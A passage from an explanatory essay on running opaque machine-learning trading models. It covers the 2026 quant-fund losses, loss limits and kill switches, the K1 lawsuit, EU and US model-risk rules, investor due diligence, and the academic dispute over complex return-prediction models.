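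The damage was worst in China, where the best-known firm hit was High-Flyer, the fund manager that Liang Wenfeng ran before he founded the AI company DeepSeek. *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, credits Liang with being the first in China to use deep learning in trading models. In the week ended July 17, a High-Flyer fund that aims to beat the CSI 1000, an index of small Chinese companies, fell 15.7%, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026).

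The index itself fell more than 12% that week, so at least three quarters of the loss came from the market that the clients had chosen to invest in. The model, the optimiser and luck account for the rest, which is less than four percentage points. Before that week, the fund had beaten its index by 24 percentage points a year for almost eight years. That record is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the chance that the strategy is broken, although High-Flyer has presumably changed its models since the early years.

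HanTak, another Chinese quant firm, lost an estimated 16.1% on a similar fund and explained the loss in a letter to its investors. Stocks with strong momentum had begun to fall sharply at the end of June. Factors that had usually offset one another, including momentum and short-term reversal (the tendency of stocks that fell last week to rebound), then lost money at the same time. Volatility was also about 50% higher than in 2025. This explanation is the fourth kind in the table, a changed market, and anyone with daily prices can check it. It is also convenient for HanTak, which described the conditions as an extreme environment that "the entire industry" faced.

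Other firms' results give HanTak some support. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报 reported in *中国量化基金7月重挫 梁文锋旗下基金跌逾20%* that Chinese quant funds that only buy stocks lost an average of 17% in July, and just 4% of more than 1,300 products made money. When nearly every fund loses money, a fault in one firm's model is unlikely to be the main cause.

Many Chinese investors blamed quant funds for the market's fall. 虎嗅网's commentator partly agrees, arguing that similar momentum strategies and stop-loss rules led funds to sell into falling prices, which set off more selling. But he attributes the fall mainly to shocks from abroad, investors taking profits, and new share issues that drew money away. *Quant funds blamed for China's market decline. Data suggests they softened fall* (Wu, 2026) reports data showing that quant funds bought more shares than they sold. Both accounts could be right, because quant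 funds can be net buyers as a group even while some sell under pressure.

Mingshi, a Shanghai firm, let its model buy more technology stocks during the panic, even though the model's preference for them had contributed to the firm's July losses. The strategy gained 16.6% in the first week of August and was up 25.4% for the year by August 14, The Straits Times' *China’s quant funds snap back in sign of resilience after rout* reports. Mingshi told its investors that this reaffirmed the value of leaving decisions to the model.

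One recovery is weak evidence for that. Mingshi ranked first among 65 quant firms with different policies, and the top firm's policy will always appear to have worked. If technology stocks had kept falling, the same purchases would have made the loss much worse. By August 7, fewer than 8% of the Chinese quant funds that only buy stocks had fully recovered their July losses, compared with 13.5% of all Chinese hedge funds. After the average loss of 17%, a fund needed to gain about 20% to recover, but the funds that try to beat an index gained an average of 9.1% in the first week of August.

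Some funds also couldn't afford to do nothing. A Hong Kong fund run by Jupiter Research Capital lost about 43% between the start of July and July 24, according to cash.ch's *Asiatischer Hedgefonds bricht wegen KI-Problematik um mehr als 40 Prozent ein*. Its strategy was supposed to cancel out market movements, but it invested two to four times its clients' money. At three times, a loss of about 14% on the investments becomes a 43% loss for the fund. The founder of Minghong, a large Chinese quant firm, is a director of Jupiter, and Minghong's own market-neutral strategy was still up 4% for the year. Chinese quant firms usually don't borrow for such products at home, but Jupiter's holdings aren't public, so borrowing may not account for the whole difference between the two.

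Quant funds elsewhere had very different results in July. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) cites people close to the firms as saying that a stock fund at Renaissance Technologies, one of the oldest quant firms, gained 9.2% and a Two Sigma fund gained 0.6%. Institutional Investor's *CTAs Hit Trouble as Market Trends Reverse* reports that an index of trend-following funds fell 2.7%. July was therefore bad for particular markets and bets, not for algorithmic trading in general. None of these reports separates learned models from hand-written rules, so they can't show whether opaque models did worse than simple ones.

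### Loss limits at multi-strategy funds

Multi-strategy funds divide their money among many small teams, called pods, and rely heavily on loss limits. Many require a team to start selling once it has lost 5% and may close the team at 7.5%, according to Hindustan Times. A team that borrows heavily can reach these limits quickly. If it controls $5 of shares for every $1 of capital, a 1% fall in those shares wipes out 5% of its capital, which is enough to reach the first limit.

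According to the table above, a 7.5% limit would close a sound strategy with 10% volatility after about a year on average. With 5% volatility, the same limit would close a sound strategy after about eight years and a broken one after about two and a quarter. The limits therefore suit low-volatility teams much better. They also become stricter when markets become more volatile, because a sound team whose volatility doubles from 5% to 10% would then last about one year on average instead of eight.

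A multi-strategy fund can also afford to close some sound teams because it can move their money elsewhere. In the earlier example, the strategy that lost 8% has an expected return of 7.8%, compared with 9% for a similar strategy that hasn't had a bad quarter. If moving the money costs 1%, the fund recovers that cost in about ten months. A firm with only one strategy can't make this switch, so copying these limits would cost it much more.

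The calculation assumes that the teams' trades are unrelated. Hindustan Times points out that keeping them unrelated became hard in 2026, because even a bet on copper can depend on demand from AI data centres. Mint's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff* reports that hedge funds went into July with historically high exposure to momentum and crowded trades, and that the multi-strategy firms Millennium and Balyasny lost 2.1% and 1.5% that month. If thirty teams own the same shares, they reach their limits together, and the rules meant to protect the firm force it to sell all those shares at once. Its selling then causes losses at other funds, as the unknown seller's probably did in August 2007.

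Something like this happened on a smaller scale in October 2026, when technology shares fell again. Hindustan Times reports that the falls were large enough to force sales, and that Millennium's biggest fund lost 2.3%. HedgeCo.Net's *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration* (2026) reports that the multi-strategy firm Walleye lost 5.9%, its worst month since March 2020, and parted with much of its internal stock-picking team. Engineers Gate dismissed most of a team that picked stocks by studying companies. Millennium withdrew more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers after they lost money.

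Engineers Gate dismissed the team even though it could presumably have given reasons for every trade. Loss limits apply equally to a person with a detailed thesis and a neural network with none. A firm that runs many strategies can therefore control its losses without understanding them, which is a real answer to the black box problem. However, it will never find out whether many of the strategies it closed were any good.

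### Switching a model off

A firm that has lost confidence in a model can stop the model's new orders, cancel those already in the market, freeze the portfolio or sell it. The firm can take the first two steps before diagnosing the problem because they cost little and are easy to reverse, while selling is much harder to undo.

The person who sells should also know which positions belong together. In the earlier example, the fund owned $6 million of the pump maker only to hedge its $10 million short position in the valve maker. A risk officer who sees a loss on the pump maker and sells only those shares would leave the fund with a larger net bet against machinery companies. She needs to close both positions in proportion or rerun the optimiser with a lower limit on total risk.

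Selling quickly costs more, but selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to price changes. Suppose that selling a $500 million portfolio in an hour would cost $5 million, or 1%, and that spreading the sales over a week would cost $1 million. At a volatility of 10% a year, the full portfolio typically gains or loses about $7 million in a week, though this exposure shrinks as the fund sells. If the firm has found a fault that is causing losses, selling within the hour is probably worth the extra $4 million. If it only suspects that the model has stopped working, the week's gains and losses should average roughly zero, and the slower sale saves $4 million.

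Turning off one system can also start another, as happened when Knight's engineers removed the new code. A firm should therefore practise using the switch on a copy of the system and decide in advance what will replace the system, such as cash, index futures or an earlier version of the model. It should also decide who may use the switch when the head of trading is unavailable.

The firm can keep the model running on paper after that, recording its forecasts and the trades it would have made. This costs very little and provides more evidence, although simulated trades can't move prices the way real ones would. Without a written condition for restarting the model, managers will tend to switch it off after losses and on again after gains, missing rebounds like the one in August 2007. A good quarter on paper is weak evidence, like a bad quarter with real money. If the strategy that lost 8% then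 gained 8% on paper, the chance that it was broken would fall only from 22% to about 12%. Finding and fixing a fault is a much better reason to restart.

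## Answering to investors, courts and regulators

After the fund decides what to do with its pump shares, it still has to account for the loss. Its largest client will want to know what happened, and she may sue or complain to a regulator if she thinks the manager was careless. The client, the court and the regulator usually can't demand an economic reason for the purchase. The manager mainly has to show that it carefully followed the process it had described. It has to provide more only if it promised to. For example, if its brochure says that an analyst approves every purchase, the client can ask to see the approvals.

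### What the manager owes its clients

American courts read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as making an investment adviser a fiduciary, which must put its clients' interests ahead of its own. The duty of care requires the adviser to have a reasonable basis for its advice and to keep monitoring the investments it manages. The duty of loyalty requires it to disclose its conflicts of interest fully and fairly. Neither duty requires a written reason for each trade, and a careful decision that loses money isn't a breach. The SEC imposed its $90 million penalty on Two Sigma without having to explain any individual forecast.

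An adviser to a hedge fund owes this duty to the fund, not directly to its investors, although an SEC rule forbids the adviser from misleading them. Similarly, in England the fund usually appoints the manager, so investors who want to sue may have no contract with the manager, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons points out in its *Financial Markets Disputes View* (2026). The firm adds that investors accept losses from market conditions when they invest, but that failures of management may support a claim.

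Most of the loss on the pump maker would fall on the accepted side of that line. The $330,000 from the supplier's out-of-date accounts is more debatable. A client could argue that a careful manager would have noticed that the book value was wrong, and the manager could reply that it reasonably relied on a reputable supplier. Neither argument requires any knowledge of how the model works internally.

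Regulators have punished firms for misleading investors about who or what was trading. The SEC alleged that the hedge fund firm BlueCrest moved its top traders from a fund for outside investors to an internal one, replaced them with an underperforming algorithm, and didn't adequately disclose this. BlueCrest settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid $132.7 million plus a $37.3 million penalty, Investment Executive reports. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lost before a tribunal in 2023 but won on appeal in 2024, and later obtained another $101 million for investors outside the US. The complaint was that BlueCrest hadn't adequately told investors about the change of traders, so even a perfect explanation of the algorithm's trades wouldn't have answered it.

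A manager can also get into trouble by falsely claiming to use AI. Mina Tadrus, who called himself a hedge fund chief executive, pleaded guilty to defrauding investors with claims that his firm used AI for high-frequency trading. He also settled with the SEC for $4.1 million, which his criminal restitution would cover (Ruscoe, 2025, *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal*). Investors in such a fund might blame bad results on a model they can't understand, which is a good reason to ask for a replay of a trade before investing.

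### The K1 case

The lawsuit over the AI trading system K1 traces back to a lunch in Dubai in March 2017. Raffaele Costa, who ran the investment firm Tyndaris, told Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire, about a planned fund that would leave its trading entirely to AI. K1 came from an Austrian company, 42.cx. According to Financial Advisor, it would search news and social media for signs of investors' mood, predict the prices of US stock futures and send orders to a broker. Li wrote to Costa that the fund "is exactly my kind of thing". Over the next few months, Costa showed him simulations in which K1 earned double-digit returns.

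Trading began on December 19, 2017, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. The account grew to $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was Li's own cash and the rest was leverage from Citigroup. The plan was to reach about $5 billion. The account lost money in December and January, and on some days K1 didn't trade because it detected no trend that was strong enough.

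On the morning of February 14, 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise and ordered $1.5 billion of futures on it through Goldman Sachs. New figures then showed that US inflation had risen faster than expected. The index fell, and a 1.4% stop-loss closed the position at a loss of $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. The loss was less than 1% of the account but about 8% of Li's own money.

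The immediate cause of this loss was therefore easy to trace. The order, the inflation figures, the threshold and the sale were all matters of record. But the people involved disagreed about who or what should have chosen the 1.4%, as Financial Advisor describes:

| | How the stop-loss was supposed to work |
|---|---|
| Li | K1 would use deep learning to set it every day, based on conditions such as volatility |
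| Costa | People would set it, and he had told Li so |
| Daniel Mattes, founder of 42.cx | K1 only produced signals about investors' mood and wasn't designed to set stop-losses |

Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), whose authors had read both sides' legal submissions, lists stop-losses set by K1 as a feature of the arrangement. That fits Li's account better than Costa's, but no court had tested the claims in those submissions.

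The disagreement matters because the index crosses a fixed threshold much more often on turbulent days than on calm ones. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the index will fall 1.4% at some point on about 16% of days when its daily volatility is 1%, and on about 48% of days when it is 2%. A system that took volatility into account would probably have set a wider stop-loss in turbulent weeks, and perhaps bought fewer futures.

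Li's lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate", partly because the market rebounded so soon. The rebound is weak evidence for this, because a wider stop-loss would have helped on February 14 but lost more on any day when the market kept falling. An engineer could replay K1's trades with different thresholds to see which worked best, but two months of trading, with no trades on some days, would provide too little data to settle the question.

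Li and Costa also disagreed about when K1 would trade. It made one trade in the morning if it found a clear signal, but Li said he expected it to trade at the best times throughout the day. Costa's lawyers said he had described trading on several signals as an eventual ambition. In a later filing, Li's lawyers argued that Costa had won his trust by exaggerating the technicians' qualifications, for example by saying they had worked on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Mattes told reporters that none of his scientific advisers had worked on it. One of them, Vladimir Arlazarov, had developed a Soviet chess program in the 1960s, but he said he hadn't worked on K1 specifically, according to Financial Advisor.

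Li withdrew his money in February 2018. Tyndaris sued Li's investment company, VWM, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM countersued for about $23 million, saying it had invested because of misrepresentations about K1. Tyndaris's lawyers denied that Costa had exaggerated and said he had never guaranteed a profit.

To win a misrepresentation claim, VWM would have had to prove that Tyndaris made a false statement and that VWM relied on it when it invested. VWM wouldn't have had to explain why K1 predicted that the index would rise. A log of who had set the stop-loss and a dated description of how the system worked would have been far more useful to either side than an analysis of the model.

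According to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), the court was due to consider how K1 operated, how Tyndaris had described and tested it, and how much human intervention was appropriate. People often cite the dispute as the first case about who pays for an AI system's trading losses. The parties settled in May 2020, so no court ruled on that question or the others.

### Blaming the machine

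Simmons & Simmons thought a court was unlikely, in the near future, to excuse a manager from responsibility for a loss on the ground that the AI system made the decision on its own. The law firm also points out that a manager normally has to use reasonable care and skill, and that its customers may hold it accountable for a system it bought from someone else. A Canadian tribunal has rejected a similar argument outside finance. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot on its website was responsible for giving wrong advice about fares, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered the airline to pay damages, Collyer Bristow reports.

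Opacity could help a defendant under some laws, though. Thompson (2019), in *Use of AI Algorithm Triggers Lawsuit and Countersuit*, discusses a rule in Quebec that makes the custodian of a thing liable for harm from its "autonomous act", unless the custodian proves that it wasn't at fault. The custodian can normally do that by showing that nobody could have foreseen or reasonably prevented the act. If even the programmers can't predict what an AI system will do, the custodian may have a good defence. Thompson notes that Quebec's courts hadn't yet applied the rule to AI.

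I don't think this defence suits trading losses very well. A manager can't foresee which trades will fail, but it knows that some will, and it can limit how much each one loses. For example, it can cap each stock at 2% of the fund without predicting a neural network's forecast for the pump maker. The defence would be stronger if the manager had set sensible limits and the loss came from something those limits couldn't reasonably have covered.

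Courts also sometimes need to know what someone believed at the time of a trade. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore court applied the law of mistake to an algorithmic trading system. The judge called the system "largely deterministic" and looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the relevant part. This approach works for hand-written rules because a person had to think about what the program should do. It is harder to apply to a neural network, whose programmers may have had no view about pump makers, cheap stocks or any other reason for a trade. Simmons & Simmons suggest that a court might therefore treat such a system differently.

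### The EU's rules on algorithmic trading

Investors usually bring claims over past losses, but much of a regulator's interest is in preventing future ones. Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, sets out the firms' duties for algorithmic trading. The details are in a technical standard called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). These rules apply to both learned models and hand-written programs.

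Firms must test their trading algorithms before using them and again after any material change. Conformance testing, for example, checks that a program works properly with an exchange's systems. Each year, firms must also assess their algorithms, controls and governance and write a validation report, which their senior managers must approve. They must then fix any deficiencies identified in the report. Macfarlanes recommends that firms go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each one, and give clear reasons for their overall compliance status.

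In the required stress tests, a firm checks whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest volume of trading, of the previous six months. These tests have little to do with whether a strategy makes money, so a neural network could pass them while making terrible forecasts. The rules aim to keep markets orderly, and a program may lose its clients' money without disturbing the market.

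RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that haven't yet traded. It doesn't sell what the firm already owns, so if the fund's manager had used one after the pump order filled, the fund would still have owned 250,000 shares. To support the kill function, a firm must be able to link every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. High-frequency firms must also record every order in a set format, a requirement listed in a self-assessment template from the Dutch regulator, the AFM. An investigator can use these records to establish which program sent an order, but the records needn't contain the features or the forecast behind it.

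ESMA issued its February 2026 briefing on these rules partly because national supervisors had been applying them differently (ESMA, 2026). Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI explicitly, so the briefing explains how existing duties apply to it. ESMA recommends that firms consider their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment. It also expects both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor an algorithm as it trades.

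The rules come closest to requiring an explanation where they oblige firms to make sure that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Macfarlanes reports that ESMA thinks a firm using AI should also understand how the AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm could reasonably meet this expectation by knowing which inputs a model uses, roughly how its forecasts respond to them, and when it tends to fail. I doubt that a firm whose neural network trades 3,000 stocks could meet a stricter one, such as giving a written economic reason for every forecast.

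These rules leave a gap for funds because they apply to investment firms, and companies that only manage funds generally don't count as investment firms unless they trade on an exchange as members. If one party's algorithm starts an order and another party executes it, ESMA holds the second party responsible. When the pump fund sends its order to a broker, the broker may therefore have to answer for the algorithmic-trading controls even though it has never seen the forecast. The fund manager still owes its investors a duty of care under other laws, but checking the broker's compliance would not show why the fund wanted the shares.

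### Rules and statements about AI

The EU's AI Act covers many learned trading models, because its definition of an AI system includes machines that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions or decisions. The Act's heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, which generally include assessing whether a person can repay a loan but don't currently include trading. A bank's credit model and a fund's stock-picking model could therefore face very different requirements even if they were the same kind of neural network. Macfarlanes notes that some transparency duties may still apply to trading systems, and that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

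Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law when it left the EU. By 2019, the FCA was also telling firms to take responsibility for their use of AI, according to Simmons & Simmons. Customers should know when machines are involved in decisions, the firm should understand its systems well enough to explain how it uses them, and the board should be responsible for understanding that use. To meet these expectations, a firm has to explain the system as a whole, which it can often do even if it can't say why the system bought a particular stock.

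International bodies have mostly described the problem so far. In March 2025 IOSCO, which brings together the world's securities regulators, published *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*, which covers uses, risks and challenges. IOSCO's views bind fund managers only if national regulators adopt them. FESE (2025), which represents European exchanges and cites the IOSCO report in its principles, says that unpredictable outputs make it especially important to be able to audit AI systems. Making systems auditable is more achievable than making every model understandable.

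American bank regulators have written more detailed guidance on models. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance addresses banks and does not require funds to do anything. It should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Still, a fund can borrow from the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It says that checking the theory behind a model's design may be important in some cases, but that using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with other models may be more practical in others. It also recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes, having independent experts challenge the model, and continuing to monitor it. If a bank buys a model from a supplier that keeps its code secret, the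 guidance says the bank should still try to understand the model's design, the data used to develop it and its performance.

The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. If a bank owned the model that bought the pump maker, the guidance would cover a boosted-tree forecast but not a language-model agent that placed the order. The regulators said they excluded generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. For now, the systems whose reasons are hardest to check have the least specific guidance. Banks still have to decide on suitable controls for them, and the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

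SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor management of models.

### What investors ask before hiring a manager

Investors normally have more influence before they invest than after a loss. Large investors carry out due diligence, an investigation of the manager's people, strategy and controls, and usually expect the manager to be able to explain its investment process. An Institutional Investor columnist who recommends judging AI managers by their results calls this investigation "kabuki theater". He or she argues that traditional managers reveal just enough to seem understandable, so investors who reject AI managers for being opaque are applying a double standard.

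I think he is right about the double standard but wrong about the remedy, since results take so long to become informative. An investor can instead examine the process. Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, told reporters, "We can't judge the codes", so he looked at a firm's organisation and research capacity. Anthony Todd of the investment firm Aspect Capital worried that machine learning would leave a manager without an explicit hypothesis about how markets behave. An investor should ask what evidence would make the manager stop using the model, which a manager can state in advance even without a hypothesis.

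Most of the disputes over K1 concerned things that an investor could have pinned down with a few questions:

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which decisions does the model make, and which do people make? | A list of limits and settings, including any stop-loss, and who or what sets each one |
| Who built the model? | The developers' record and the manager's contract with any supplier |
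| How did you test it? | Simulated and live results, kept separate, and the number of versions tried |
| Can you trace a trade? | A replay of a past day that the investor picks |
| When would you stop using it? | Written conditions, dated before any loss |

The number of versions tested matters because a manager can get an impressive simulation by testing enough bad strategies. Suppose a firm tests 100 unrelated strategies, none of them any good, on five years of data. The best will typically show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, which at 10% volatility is a return of about 11% a year above cash. An investor who sees only that simulation cannot tell whether the strategy is any good.

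Simmons & Simmons recommend that managers work with engineers and lawyers to write one document describing the model, its data, its tests and the level of human oversight. For K1, a single sentence about the stop-loss could have removed the main disagreement. Involving lawyers can make the document vaguer, because the easiest way to avoid a false statement is to write a vague one. For example, "The system uses advanced techniques to manage risk" would fit both Li's and Costa's versions of K1.

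### An honest loss report

When reporting a loss, the manager should separate what it knows from what it infers and what it doesn't know. What it knows includes its records and any calculations that anyone could repeat from them. Estimates depend on a method, so the manager should name the method and state how much the answer changes under another one. If nobody has found the cause of the loss, the manager should list it as unknown, even though it is what the client most wants to hear.

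The manager should also look for mistakes that made money. If it investigates only losing trades, it will mislead clients about how often its system goes wrong. It is best to send these reports on a fixed schedule, not only when the manager has losses to excuse.

For the pump maker, with a few invented test results added, a report could be as short as this:

> In February we bought 250,000 shares of a pump maker at an average price of $40.10. A month later they were at $34, and the fund had lost $1.525 million, or 0.3% of its assets. Our model had forecast a return of 1% above cash, and we have reproduced that forecast from our files. However, our supplier's figure for the company's book value was out of date. With the right figure, the forecast would have been 0.5%, and we would have bought about $7.8 million of shares instead of $10 million. At the same prices, the fund would have lost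 about $330,000 less, and we will repay that amount. We estimate that $940,000 of the total loss came from falls in the whole market and in the shares of small and cheap companies. This estimate relies on how the stock behaved over the past five years, and it overlaps with the $330,000 because the extra shares fell with the market too. We think the model bought the stock mainly because it looked cheap. Two methods of analysis gave this result, as did 22 of 25 retrained copies of the model. We don't know what caused the remaining $580,000 of the loss, and we found no company news that explains it. We also don't know whether cheap pump makers are a good investment. Even if the original forecast had been exactly right, a fall this large would happen about 2% of the time. We have corrected the book value and sold about $0.7 million of the shares. We also checked the data for every other stock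 we own and found two more errors, one of which had made the fund $90,000 and the other of which had made no difference. We are still using the model. Nothing we found suggests that it has stopped working, but one month of returns is far too short to tell.

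## Deciding whether to run a model nobody can explain

The manager in that loss report admitted not knowing whether cheap pump makers are a good investment, but kept its model. It could instead have given the model less money, replaced it with a simpler one, or retired it. Managers have the same options before a new model places its first trade, and some of the most experienced people in the business disagree about which to choose.

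### Lueck and Asness

Martin Lueck co-founded AHL, one of the pioneers of trading by computer model, and is now president of Aspect Capital, which manages $9 billion. In the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he refuses to put his name on a system if "I have no idea why it took these positions". He wants to start with a hypothesis. His speciality, trend following, is based on the hypothesis that investors herd into and out of trades, so a price that has been rising tends to keep rising for a while. He is happy for language models to organise data and run tests, but he doesn't want researchers to hand a computer data and ask it to find relationships.

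The best argument for his policy is that a hypothesis also predicts when a strategy should lose money. If the profits come from herding, a trend follower should expect losses when prices suddenly reverse. Losses during long, steady trends would be a warning that the hypothesis is wrong or out of date. A manager without a hypothesis can judge only by the size of the loss, which reveals very little in a single quarter. According to Hedgeweek's summary, Lueck thinks understanding matters most when markets are under stress.

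Cliff Asness, the founder of AQR, takes more risk with unexplained patterns. He told the same newspaper in 2025 that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines". The firm was trading on patterns that its researchers sometimes couldn't explain, and using machine learning to decide how much money to put into trades. He conceded that losses would probably be "a little harder to explain" to investors, but thought the gains were clearly worth it.

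Risk.net's *AQR's Cliff Asness* reports that Asness once had doubts about using machine learning when data are limited. Even after he changed his mind, machine learning produced only about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship fund, according to Bloomberg's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025).

One argument for Asness's position is that a pattern can be real before anyone understands it, and a fund that waits for an explanation leaves the profit to others. Requiring a hypothesis also may not filter out many bad ideas, because people can easily invent a reason after they find a pattern. Even a good reason doesn't guarantee success. The simple strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated for August 2007, which bought stocks that had just fallen, lost money even though it had a well-known rationale.

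Some firms, such as multi-strategy funds, rely on tests and risk limits instead of arguing over whether to run a model nobody can explain. But a firm with only one or two strategies has to decide whether to trust those strategies.

Asness's concession could be expensive, because clients who don't understand a loss may leave sooner. Suppose a simple strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and an opaque one has 0.75, both with 10% volatility. Suppose also that clients leave the simple strategy when it falls 20% below its peak, but leave the opaque one at 10%. By the drawdown formula used earlier, the simple strategy keeps its clients for about nine years on average and the opaque one for less than two. The opaque strategy could therefore be the worse business despite its higher Sharpe ratio, unless its manager prepares clients for losses.

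### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks managers often don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. She argues that for important decisions, people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong some of the time, because if it always matched the model, the firm could use the explanation instead.

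Her argument that such models exist relies on the ties described earlier. If a great many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

One design that people can read is the generalised additive model. It forecasts with the formula

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃) + …

where each x is a feature and each g is a curve that an algorithm fitted to past data. Unlike a linear model, it can learn that moderately cheap stocks do well but extremely cheap ones don't. An analyst can print every curve and read off exactly how much cheapness added to a forecast. She can also forbid shapes that make no sense to her, for example by requiring that more debt never raises the forecast.

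This design handles interactions poorly. The shipping company's 4% forecast came mostly from an interaction, and the closest additive model gives only 3.25%, as in the LIME example. Adding a small table for the combination of cheapness and momentum fixes this and keeps the model readable. But dozens of features can form thousands of pairs, so the analyst has to pick a few and may leave out some that matter.

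A readable model might not satisfy Lueck. A curve could show that the model gives its highest forecasts to companies with moderate debt, even if nobody knew why. The firm would know the model's rule, which an opaque model's owner often can't state, but it would still lack a hypothesis to explain it.

A small model can also be just as hard to read as a large one. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) describes a search through 432 million candidate factors for a combination that would earn a high return for its risk. The method needs at most 180 of them at a time. At the largest scale, this sparse portfolio had a simulated Sharpe ratio of 3.59, against 3.53 for a dense one that used all the candidates, although the dense portfolio did better when there were fewer candidates. A list of the sparse portfolio's factors would still tell a client almost nothing, because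 each factor came from the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of company characteristics.

### The virtue of complexity

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) makes the strongest academic case for complex models. It argues that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that a model can forecast better when it has more parameters than observations, which many statisticians would have expected to be disastrous. Bryan Kelly works at both AQR and Yale, and Semyon Malamud consults for AQR, which sells strategies that use machine learning. This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent checks, and there have been several.

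The best-known version of the model sets how much to invest in the whole US stock market each month. It starts with 15 predictors, such as dividend yields, interest rates and last month's return. A program multiplies them by random weights, adds them up and takes the sine and cosine of the total. It repeats this with new random weights until it has 12,000 features. A regression then fits a coefficient to each feature using only the last 12 months of returns. Fitting so many coefficients to so little data would normally produce wild forecasts, so the regression uses the smallest coefficients that fit, or shrinks them further with a penalty on their size.

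This appeared to work very well. The summary of an early version of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* attributed the gains largely to the models' "remarkable ability to predict recessions". *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reported similar benefits in every asset class it covered.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offers a much duller explanation. When a regression has more features than months of data, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in those months. The weights depend on how similar the predictors were in each month to what they are today. With random features like these, the similarity of two months is roughly

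e^(−2d²)

where d is the distance between their predictors. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the last one, and the model gives the most weight to recent returns. When the predictors jump around, every past month looks less similar, so all the weights shrink and the model invests less. The 12,000 features therefore amount to a bet that recent returns will continue, with smaller bets in turbulent times.

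To test this, Nagel built a rule that anyone can follow. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. He compared this rule with the complex model using the information ratio, which is the average return that the market doesn't account for, divided by the volatility of that return. The complex model scored 0.255 and the simple rule 0.388. Controlling for the simple rule removed about two thirds of the complex model's extra return, and the remainder was statistically insignificant.

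He also gave the model artificial returns that tended to reverse, and it lost money because it kept betting that they would continue. It made these bets because of how it was built, not because it had learned from the data that they paid. They happened to make money in the actual history, mostly before the 1970s.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion with a version of the model that includes a constant term. These are the yearly Sharpe ratios they found:

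| | Holding the market | Complex model | Average of the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The last column shows a strategy that uses the average return of the past 12 months as its forecast. The complex model's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with that strategy's over the whole period. When Guo and colleagues used the data to set how much to shrink the coefficients, the model typically behaved as if it had about 2.5 parameters, not 12,000. They also trained 100 versions of the model on predictors from the wrong dates, and about two thirds of them had a higher Sharpe ratio than the version trained on the right dates.

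Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. Some of the dispute is about details of the tests. One critic, Daniel Buncic, added a constant term and averaged the forecasts from different random features before measuring performance, and found that simple models then did better. According to the lecture slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud answer that they left the constant out to keep the model from merely learning momentum. They also argue, as Nagel reports, that an average of many simple models is really a complex model. That is a fair point, and it matters for transparency too, because an average of a thousand small models is hard to interpret.

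Their more ambitious reply is that the tests underestimate what there is to find. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a lower limit for the R² that someone who knew the true pattern could achieve:

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

L measures how much a model's forecasts worsen because it fits noise, and it can be computed from the predictors alone. If L is 0.3 and returns are completely unpredictable, the model should have an R² of about −30%. If it scores −4% instead, real predictability must have offset most of the loss from fitting noise, and the formula gives a true R² of at least 20%. The reported lower limit for the US market is about that size, although the best models reach a monthly R² of only 1% to 2%.

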